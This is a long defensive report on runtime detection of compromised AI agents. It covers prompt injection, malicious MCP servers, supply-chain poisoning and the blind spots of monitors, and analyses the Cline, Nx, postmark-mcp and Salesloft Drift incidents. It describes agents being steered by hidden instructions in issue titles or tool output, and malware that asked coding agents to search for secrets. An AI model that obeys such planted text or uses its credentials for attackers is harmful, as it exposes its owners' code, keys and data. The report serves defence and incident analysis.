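# Detecting lateral movement and credential misuse by compromised AI agents at runtime

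## What a compromised AI agent can reach, and where it can be watched

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell, a file system or a web service. To do useful work on a company's systems, it needs network access and credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, an API key or a token. An agent is compromised when its actions serve an attacker, who can then use all of the agent's access. Credential misuse is using a valid credential for a purpose its owner did not intend. Lateral movement is going from one compromised system or account to others in the same organisation or its suppliers.

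Runtime detection means trying to spot lateral movement or credential misuse while the agent is working, from records of what it does. Companies can also scan an agent's tools before deploying it and trim its permissions. Both help, but an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and an attacker can use whichever ones remain. The attacker's requests are hard to spot because they arrive under the agent's name, with valid credentials, and often at services the agent uses every day.

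### The agent loop and its credentials

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool, such as one that lists the files in a directory. The harness makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls.

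The model picks its next action from text that includes tool output, so a web page, log line or bug report can steer the agent once the agent reads it. The tools also run under different limits. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits file and network access. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Those servers have to enforce their own limits, and they can change the list of tools they offer during a conversation.

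The simplest credential an agent holds is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone with a copy can use it. An OAuth token usually gives narrower access. A user or administrator approves certain kinds of access, and the application receives a token for those instead of a password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OAuth as MCP's main method of authorising agents.

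Agents inside a company's own infrastructure often use service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, a program can authenticate to the cluster with a service-account token. It can also use the same account to obtain short-lived credentials from the cloud provider, as Podala Narasimha explains in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), so one account can give access to both the cluster and the cloud provider's services.

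How long a credential lasts and how many programs share it matter as much as its type. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations keep them unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them poorly. If five agents share one key, a service's log also cannot show which of them acted.

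### Three routes to compromise

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads while working. David C's 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the database engine treat user input strictly as data. That fix can't be applied to a language model, because it predicts the next token from one continuous run of text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), reaches the same conclusion but cites David C for it, so it isn't independent support.

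In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters software that the agent or its machine later loads, such as a package, a container image or a "skill" (a folder of instructions and scripts for agents). The attacker need not manipulate the model, because the altered code can run directly with the agent's privileges. ASD's ACSC specifically warns about agents that load new packages as they run, and about malicious tools published under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

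A malicious tool comes from an MCP server that is hostile or that an attacker has taken over. The server can hide instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding what to call, or in the results it returns. It can also misuse any data and tokens the agent sends it. Reviewing the server at installation gives limited protection, because its operator can change descriptions and responses later.

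The routes overlap, and real attacks combine them. In February 2026, a researcher showed how one sentence in the title of a GitHub issue could lead to a poisoned release of the coding assistant Cline. Podala Narasimha proposes that defenders always assume that the attacker controls every tool call and its arguments after a successful injection. This is pessimistic, since models sometimes ignore injected instructions or carry them out badly, but it keeps a defence from depending on the model's good behaviour. The route still matters to an investigator, because an injection leaves the attacker's text in the agent's own record, whereas a poisoned package may leave only a routine install command there.

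### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

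The access checks worked correctly, but the compiler had authority from both its operators and its user and could not specify which it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not make it the output file.

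An agent is a deputy of this kind because it acts with its owner's authority and reads text from anyone. David C argues that it is worse than an ordinary confused deputy, which programmers can repair by tying each action to the right authority. A language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it receives the owner's request and the attacker's instructions as the same kind of input. On this view, defenders should focus on fixed limits outside the model and on logs good enough to reveal an attack.

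Audit logs can also fail to reveal an attack, as ASD's ACSC illustrates with a hypothetical procurement agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs "appear legitimate" because a trusted agent performed every action.

### Lateral movement in three kinds of hop

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. This often means pivoting through several machines and accounts to reach the target. Lateral movement with valid credentials predates AI agents. The catalogue already covers logins to cloud services with valid accounts and the use of stolen application tokens, and it notes that using legitimate credentials with a system's own tools may be stealthier than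 using remote access tools an attacker installs.

*AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) argues that an agent's abuse of its access differs from familiar credential abuse, in which the attacker obtains a token and replays it. In what Schneider calls agent-mediated movement, the attacker never touches the token and only influences the agent that holds it. This makes detection harder, because a stolen token may arrive at a service from a strange address or an unfamiliar program, while a manipulated agent sends its requests from the usual machine with the usual software.

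*Detecting AI Agent Lateral Movement in Kubernetes* (Ben Naim, 2026) sorts an agent's possible moves into three kinds, according to where the evidence appears. A network hop is a connection to a machine or service that the agent has never contacted, and it appears in network records and in the kernel of the agent's own machine. An identity hop is a change in the credential or role behind the agent's requests, such as the first use of an administrative role, and it appears in cloud and cluster audit logs. The third kind is a request passed to another tool or agent, which then reaches something new on the first agent's behalf. It appears in records of tool calls and of messages between agents. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker in a customer-support agent's scheduling component moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

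Each hop can be authorised because access rules apply to one request at a time and cover only whether a given identity may take a given action on a given resource. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to read bug reports, run scripts, and use the deployment role when it ships a release. Those permissions don't stop it from using the deployment role on instructions from a stranger's bug report. The order of the actions and the reason for them make this misuse, but access rules normally record neither.

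Ben Naim proposes attributing all the events to one agent and comparing the whole sequence with that agent's baseline, a model of its normal behaviour, while discounting changes that coincide with a software rollout. Ben Naim works for ARMO, which sells a product built on this idea, and the article reports no measurements, so it supports the classification better than the remedy. Agents also do unfamiliar things without any attacker, and from the outside these can look much like theft. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) describes a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent uploaded data to a public paste site without authorisation, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

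### Four places to watch one agent

Suppose a coding agent repairs failing tests for a software company. It holds a repository token that can read all the company's code, and a cloud key that is meant for fetching test data but can also assume a deployment role. An outsider files a bug report containing hidden instructions. The agent reads the report and runs the setup script recommended in it. The script opens the file containing the cloud key, connects to an internal database that the agent has never used, and assumes the deployment role. Finally, the agent asks a remote MCP server, which has the repository token, to fetch a second private repository.

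| Step | Trajectory | System calls | Network traffic | Audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the bug report | Full text, including the hidden instructions | A connection and some data received | Encrypted traffic to the usual code host | An ordinary read with the repository token |
| Script opens the key file | Only the command that started the script, and its output | File path and the program that opened it | Nothing | Nothing |
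| Script contacts the database | Nothing, unless the script prints it | Address and port | A new pair of machines, with time and volume | A login, if the database keeps a log |
| Script takes on the deployment role | Nothing, unless the script prints it | A connection to the cloud provider | Encrypted traffic to a familiar host | Key, role, time and source address |
| MCP server fetches the repository | Tool name, arguments and result | A connection to the MCP server | Encrypted traffic to the MCP server | Token and repository name |

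The trajectory is the record of the agent's prompt, tool calls and tool outputs. It is the only one of the four places that contains both the task and the attacker's text, so it is the natural place to look for why the agent acted as it did. But Bühler and colleagues point out that its smallest unit is a single action, so when an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the trajectory records only the command, not the files it read or the hosts it contacted. The trajectory is also the agent's own account, which may not be honest if the agent is compromised. Some model providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. Many monitors use a second language model to judge the trajectory, and hostile text in the trajectory can mislead that model too.

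System calls show what happened inside the script. To open a file, connect to a network address or start another program, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call, and Linux has a different call for each of these actions. Because every program on the machine depends on system calls, a monitor can use them to follow the agent's whole process tree, which is the agent and every program it starts, directly or indirectly.

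The usual monitoring tool on Linux is eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel verifies each program before accepting it, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the opening of a file. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that this requires no change to the kernel or to the monitored application. The monitoring code also runs outside the agent's process, so it is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with. This protection assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and that the attacker has not gained kernel-level privileges, as *Agent-Warden* (2026), a paper on another eBPF monitor, states explicitly.

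*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, observes that a kernel monitor records system calls for connections, writes and program starts, but not what they mean, such as "send email" or "query database". In the example, it would record that the key file was opened, but not whether the tests needed it. It also covers only its own machine, so it would miss the work done on the remote MCP server. ASD's ACSC lists tools that operate outside the monitoring boundary among the main obstacles to accounting for what an agent did.

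Network traffic shows which machines communicate, when and how much. A sensor on the network keeps working even if the attacker controls the agent's machine. The new database connection would stand out to anyone who knew which connections the agent normally makes. But encryption usually hides the contents of traffic, so the request to switch to the deployment role looks nearly the same as the daily request for test data, which goes to the same cloud provider.

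An audit log is a service's own record of who logged in and what they did. The switch of role and the second repository both appear there explicitly. Unlike the other three places, audit logs also cover an attacker who copies the cloud key and uses it from a different computer, because the cloud provider records the request even though the agent's machine is not involved. The log does not show what prompted a request, and often does not show on whose behalf the agent made it. Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that the service can check the authority of both. Practice was far from settled in February 2026, when Booth and colleagues were still asking industry how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation.

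### Recording, alerting and blocking

A monitor that records keeps evidence for later. One that alerts applies a rule or a model to the evidence and notifies a person or another system. One that blocks stops the action, or the program behind it, before the harm is done. The same sensor can serve all three purposes. Podala Narasimha discusses two widely used eBPF tools. Falco supplies detection rules, while Tetragon can both detect and enforce.

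Research systems that record an agent's actions may not raise alerts while the agent is running. AgentSpy, built by Bühler and colleagues, records the system calls and network traffic of an agent in an isolated environment. Its security rules include prohibitions on actions such as reading a private key, which a single system call is enough to detect, so in principle it could raise an alert immediately. However, AgentSpy copies out and analyses its recordings only after the run ends. This suits testing but would be too late to stop a stolen key from being sent out. A late alert is still useful because the owner can revoke the key before the thief gets much use from it.

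Blocking requires more certainty because each mistake interrupts legitimate work. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* accepts kernel-level blocking for fixed prohibitions, such as a forbidden address or file path. It rules out relying on the kernel alone when a decision depends on context, because a kernel monitor cannot tell whether an action fits the user's intent. ASD's ACSC suggests an automatic pause as a middle course for unusual patterns, and wants a person to approve any request to delete logs. David C adds that a run of failed tool calls is an easy signal to look for and may reveal early injection attempts, since attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works.

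### Measuring a monitor

Evaluations of these systems often use four measures. Recall is the share of attacks that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events or runs that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their effect.

Suppose the coding agent completes 1,000 runs, and an attacker tries to subvert 20 of them. A monitor flags 16 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 harmless runs.

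- Recall is 16/20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%.
- Precision is 16/65, or about 25%, so three alerts in four are false, and the proportion gets worse as attacks get rarer.

Calculating the attack success rate also requires knowing how many attacks would have succeeded without the monitor. Suppose 15 of the 20 would have, a rate of 75%, and 3 of those 15 are among the four the monitor missed. If the monitor blocks every flagged run in time, the rate falls to 3/20, or 15%. If it only sends alerts and nobody responds in time, the rate stays at 75%, even though recall is the same.

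The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per run or per system call. If each harmless run contains 500 system calls and each false alarm comes from one call, the same 49 mistakes amount to 5% of runs but only 0.01% of calls. Bühler and colleagues report no false positives across 50 runs. Even if all 50 were harmless, the true rate could still be as high as nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Their rules detected four of the five categories of attack they tried, but that is weak evidence of the share of individual attempts the rules would catch.

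## Three compromises on record: Cline, Nx and postmark-mcp

Calculating measures such as recall requires knowing which runs were attacks. In a real incident, investigators have to work that out afterwards from whatever records survive. For three incidents between August 2025 and February 2026, maintainers and researchers published enough to reconstruct most of what happened, though some important links remain guesses.

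### A triage agent next to the release keys

Cline is an open-source coding assistant hosted publicly on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its makers added an AI agent to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran as a workflow, GitHub's name for an automated job that starts when something happens in a repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it could run shell commands, read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the source code. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the only secret the agent could reach directly was its key for using Claude.

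The triage workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could put instructions there. Workflows in a GitHub repository can share a cache, a store of files that saves time on later runs, and Cline's nightly release workflow loaded software from the same cache. The release workflow also had the tokens for publishing Cline on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and on two marketplaces for editor extensions. Those tokens could publish production releases as well as nightly ones. Anyone who could run code in the triage workflow could therefore plant files in the cache and wait for the release workflow to run them.

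The attacker only has to leave a file where a more privileged job will pick it up. Ben Naim's three kinds of hop don't quite cover this move, because it requires no new network connection, change of identity or request to another agent. The change of identity comes later, when somebody uses the stolen token.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent obeyed in every attempt. In a later note quoted by the AI Incident Database, he stresses that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens, but staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked their work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token.

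The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing credential. But an npm token still worked, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

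The only substantive change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads and says Microsoft noticed a rise in OpenClaw installations. The editor extensions, which had about 5 million installs, were unaffected because Cline had replaced their tokens correctly. Cline calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but its users still ended up with an agent they had not chosen to install. The company's post-mortem omits who noticed the rogue release and how.

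### Was the injection the source of the token?

Cline has confirmed that the flaw existed and that someone published version 2.3.0 with a stolen npm token. Its advisory in the vulnerability database OSV (2026) describes the token only as compromised. The post-mortem explains the flaw and then the misuse of the "still-active token", which suggests a link between them, but it never states that anyone injected instructions into the triage agent.

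The best evidence for a connection comes from Khan, who had been checking Cline's public build records since he found the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release runs failed oddly, with a routine clean-up step ending without any output. Khan recognised this as a symptom of Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache tampering. The npm publishing workflow failed in the same way. Someone therefore probably tampered with the cache and got code into the jobs that held the tokens, about a week before Khan went public. The symptom appears when the tool misfires, so a successful run could have left Khan much less evidence.

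It is less clear how that person got into the cache. Khan calls the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but says he can't be sure. Neither he nor Cline identifies a malicious issue or a run in which the agent obeyed one, so the attacker could have had another way into the build system. It is also an assumption, though a natural one, that the same person tampered with the cache in January and published the release in February.

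Later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the same flaw was exploited. Schneider acknowledges that the advisory does not establish the full chain and calls it "very likely", yet presents it as fact in the article's opening. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* adds that an unknown actor found Khan's demonstration in his test repository and used it against Cline. Grith also says Cline discovered its token mistake on 11 February, but the messages Khan reproduces show the company still insisting that day that everything was fixed. The correction came on 17 February, after the rogue release.

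Prompt injection is still the best available explanation. The agent's trajectory from late January could settle the question, if a copy survives. Khan was able to see the agent's install command after turning on debug logging in his copy of the workflow. Cline's own workflow did not have that setting, so its records may have contained less.

### Nx: malware that asked coding agents for help

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about 6 million installs a week. Here too an attacker used a minor GitHub workflow to get an npm publishing token, but no AI agent was involved at that stage. OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline.

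On 21 August 2025 the Nx team added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. A flaw in it let commands in a title run on the build machine, and someone pointed this out on X that evening. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but it remained on older branches. On 24 August an attacker used the copy on one of those branches to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent the npm token to an outside address.

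The attacker began publishing malicious versions on 26 August at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time and released eight versions of the main package in about two hours. Once installed, these versions collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) along with GitHub and npm tokens. They also looked for command-line coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any they found to search for files that might contain secrets. They then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

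The coding agents legitimately had their users' access to files, plus a login to a model provider. The malware was already running with the same file access, so the agents gave it no new permissions. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests the attacker wanted flexibility and perhaps a better chance of avoiding detection. The agents' own code was intact. The request came from a program running as their user, and they had little besides its wording to indicate that the user had not made it.

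This part of the attack worked poorly. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems, or 26%, had produced the list of files. Wiz likewise found that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian attributes much of the failure to agents that refused, and describes refusal as a possible security control.

According to Wiz's breakdown, Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, but other searches failed because an account had run out of credit or a setting was wrong. Google's Gemini often could not look outside its working folder. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker also reworded the request during the attack, and the refusal rate changed with the wording, so a defender could hardly rely on refusals.

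Ordinary code stole most of the secrets. Wiz counted more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak, but found fewer than 100 valid ones in the 20,000 files it recovered from the AI-assisted searches.

### From stolen tokens to private code and cloud accounts

Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets were exposed in public repositories. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. Some victims did not use Nx but were compromised when they opened the VS Code editor with the Nx Console extension, which installed the latest Nx package to check its version.

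On 28 August, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz reports over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counts 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. Starting on 31 August, attackers used two more compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

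Another victim lost control of its cloud account. Wiz traces this break-in to the Nx malware in its threat database and attributes it to a group known as UNC6426. The group used a stolen GitHub token to explore the company's repositories, then extracted more secrets from its build system. It then exploited a trust arrangement between GitHub and Amazon's cloud based on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets a GitHub workflow prove its identity to the cloud provider and get a temporary key instead of storing a permanent one. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) puts the time from the compromise of the developer's machine to full administrator access at under 72 hours.

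After their incidents, Cline and Nx both switched to OpenID Connect for publishing to npm, which eliminates the long-lived token that attackers stole in each case. The UNC6426 break-in showed that an attacker who controls a trusted workflow can still get a valid credential from it. The resulting log entry will show a workflow that the company trusts.

Many victims also left stolen credentials active. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories containing them. The share fell to roughly 5% only when GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Cline's token stayed valid for eight days after the company thought it had dealt with the problem. A better detector would not have fixed either case, because people already knew about the exposure.

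### How Nx's users and maintainers found out

Users noticed the malicious releases before the Nx team did. One opened a GitHub issue at 8:30 p.m. on 26 August, two hours after the first release. Another reported the packages to npm at 9:54, and a member of the Nx team saw the issue at 9:58. By 10:44 npm had removed the malicious versions of the main packages, a little over four hours after they appeared. Two smaller packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning.

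Strumpflohner (2025) writes in *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, that the team detected the attack because the packages lacked provenance signing. Provenance is a signed record linking a package to the source code and build that produced it. Going by the advisory's timeline, the users' reports came first, and the team then saw from the missing signature that the releases had not come from its own build system. The signature was missing from the first malicious version onwards, so an automatic check could have caught the attack at 6:32 p.m. But npm installs unsigned packages, and nobody was running such a check. Nx has since added one to its own tools.

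On 24 August, two days before the first malicious release, GitHub's audit log recorded the attacker's proposed change at 5:04 p.m. and the deletion of a publishing run at 5:11. The attacker had tried to remove the evidence by deleting branches and runs, but the log entries remained. The Nx team connected them to the theft on 27 August, half an hour after someone drew its attention to the malicious commit. The team can no longer read the deleted proposal, so its account of the token theft is partly inference. But it has the log entries and reproduced the attack, so its account is much better supported than the prompt-injection explanation for Cline.

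### postmark-mcp: the hidden copy

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, which let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and says its own service was unaffected. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the author had copied Postmark's legitimate code from GitHub and later added one line. That line sent a blind copy of outgoing messages to an address the author controlled.

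The server needed a Postmark token and the full text of each message to do its job. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code of version 1.0.18, in which the server uses the token only to contact Postmark. The author could misuse the token without stealing it, since the server could use it to make the copies.

The server has two tools for sending messages, one for ordinary emails and one that fills in templates. In the printed code, only the first adds the hidden copy, so Koi slightly overstates the problem when it writes that the server copied every email. The server did not have access to a user's whole mailbox, but the messages that passed through it could still contain password resets, invoices or internal documents.

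By Snyk's timeline, version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, so all fifteen clean versions and the first malicious one, 1.0.16, came out within about two days. That left little time for the clean versions to build users' trust, as Koi says they did. The package was gone from npm by 25 September.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimates that 300 organisations were leaking a combined 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but calls this a guess. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, including the clean versions. A download can also be a repeat installation or an automated copy. Koi, Snyk and Postmark do not identify any confirmed victims.

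Koi discovered the malicious code by examining the package, not by watching an agent at work. Its "risk engine" flagged a change in the package's behaviour at version 1.0.16, immediately by Koi's account, and its researchers then read the code. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, about eight days after the malicious version was released. When Koi contacted the package's author, he did not reply but deleted the package. That stopped new installations, but existing copies kept working and leaking emails.

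### Where the evidence was, and who was looking

| Event | Earliest known trace | Who picked it up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected tampering with Cline's releases | Failed nightly builds from 31 January | Khan, who published them on 9 February | 9 days |
| Theft of Nx's npm token | GitHub audit log, 24 August | The Nx team, after a tip | Nearly 3 days |
| Malicious Nx release | Missing provenance, 26 August | A user, who reported the release itself | 2 hours |
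| Malicious postmark-mcp release | Changed package code, by 17 September | Koi, in a public report on 25 September | About 8 days |

Agents' trajectories would have been useful in two of the cases. If someone did inject instructions into Cline's triage agent, the text was in its prompt. On the machines that installed Nx, the coding agents received the malware's request in plain language, and some explicitly refused it. Such a refusal would make a good alert, but the agents' replies went to the malware. In the postmark-mcp case, even a perfect record of the trajectory would not have helped, because the server's reply to the agent confirmed the message, its recipient and its subject but omitted the hidden copy.

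Of the three compromises, a system-call monitor would have been most likely to detect Nx. Installing a package does not normally start a coding agent that searches the user's files, so this would have stood out in the process tree. But GitGuardian found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, so Linux monitors built on eBPF would have missed most of the victims. For postmark-mcp, the system calls would have looked the same as for any email sent through Postmark.

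Monitoring network traffic might also have caught only some of these transfers. The altered Nx workflow sent the npm token to an address that the team did not recognise, which might have stood out against a list of the build machine's usual destinations. But the malware on users' machines uploaded its results to GitHub, which developers contact all day. Snyk advised companies to block connections to the domain that received the postmark-mcp copies. Blocking it only on a company's own network could not have stopped the copies, because Postmark's servers delivered them.

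All three incidents left traces in service logs, if GitHub's build records count as logs. Postmark's email logs were the obvious place to look for the extra recipient, but Koi, Snyk and Postmark told users to check them only after Koi had found the malicious line in the code. Khan was the only person known to have been checking such records regularly, and he did not work for Cline.

A company that watched its audit logs closely could still have missed the first wave of Nx thefts, because the malware often created its repositories in employees' personal GitHub accounts. The later wave was easier to detect because attackers connected through the Tor anonymity network, used a scripting tool instead of a browser, and made private repositories public, a change that GitHub logs. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority said they hadn't known about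 it.

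## The Salesloft Drift thefts: stolen agent tokens seen through login records

In August 2025, the same month as the Nx attack, someone used stolen OAuth tokens to log in to many companies' accounts with Salesforce, an online service for managing sales and customer support, and copy customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the sales-software company Salesloft. One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a timeline of the theft that is accurate to the second. The timeline shows unusually clearly what a service's logs contain when someone misuses an agent's credential.

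### How one supplier's tokens opened hundreds of accounts

Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company, and had connected Drift to the Salesforce account where staff handled support requests. Other companies had similar connections. Each connection depended on an OAuth token, and Salesloft kept its customers' tokens in Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, months before the thefts, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. During that time, the attacker downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered either the GitHub account or the AWS environment,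 or why the company kept the tokens there.

On this account, the attack was ordinary token theft rather than the agent-mediated movement that Schneider describes, because the attacker didn't need to manipulate the chat agent.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks confirmed they were among the victims. CyberScoop reported that the data stolen from Zscaler included customers' names, job titles, phone numbers and licensing details, and the text of some support cases.

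Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but Google corrected this on 28 August. The attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to access email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

### Why a stolen token works

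To connect Drift, an administrator logs in to Salesforce, passes any password and second-factor checks the company requires, and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues an access token, which Drift attaches to each request. Salesforce can also issue a refresh token, which Drift exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Drift can use both tokens without the administrator present.

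The service checks that the token in each request is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested access. With an ordinary bearer token, it does not check who is holding the token, so a thief with a copy gets the same response as the agent. The thief is not asked for a password or second factor, because the administrator already passed those checks when approving the connection.

OAuthSentry's *OAuth application intelligence*, a guide to OAuth attacks, notes that a stolen token carries confirmation that the user passed a second factor at the original login. A single use of the token from a new address can therefore look like a routine sign-in by software in the login record.

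Thieves replay human users' tokens in the same way. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) summarises a campaign, uncovered by the security company Huntress, in which attackers captured tokens after victims had completed two-factor authentication. They got into 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organisations, but they made more than 200,000 attempts for 497 successful sign-ins, and a defender can easily set an alert for that many failures. Cloudflare's timeline of the Drift thefts, by contrast, contains no failed Salesforce logins.

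Revoking access does not always stop a thief immediately. WWT, a technology consultancy, explains that disabling an application's identity in Microsoft's login system prevents it from getting new tokens, but a token the thief already holds can work for up to an hour. A Microsoft feature closes this gap by checking for such changes in near real time. In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

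### Eight days in Cloudflare's logs

The earliest trace of the attacker that Cloudflare (2025) found was from 11:51 UTC on 9 August, when the attacker used TruffleHog, an open-source tool that finds and tests secrets, to check a Cloudflare API token. The check failed because the token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests that the attacker could have found it in another Drift customer's data. The check came from an AWS address, and at 22:14 on 12 August the attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from the same address with the stolen Drift credential.

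One second after logging in, the attacker requested a list of every type of record in the account. The following evening, they looked up how support cases were structured and ran a broad query that returned a fairly large batch. On 14 August they explored for hours, counting the accounts, contacts and users, studying how staff handled cases, and confirming that this was a live system rather than a test copy. They also looked up the API usage limits, which Cloudflare believes they wanted to stay within to avoid detection.

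The attacker returned on 16 August, after a gap of more than two days, to count the support cases. The main theft happened the next day, from a different address at the hosting company DigitalOcean. The attacker logged in at 11:11:23, started a bulk export 33 seconds later, and copied the text of the support cases, but not their attachments, in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. At 11:15:42 the attacker deleted the export job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from other log entries. Larsen and colleagues also report that the attacker deleted query jobs without damaging the logs.

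Attackers can find credentials in support cases because customers sometimes paste keys and logs into them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity associated with them. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker's main purpose was to collect credentials. They saw the attacker search stolen data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

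Any of those secrets could give access to a system with no connection to Drift or Salesforce, perhaps one belonging to a customer of the company that lost the data. Neither Google nor Cloudflare describes a confirmed break-in of this kind. The closest case is the failed token check on 9 August, which is only possibly linked to another victim.

### Which signs stood out, and when

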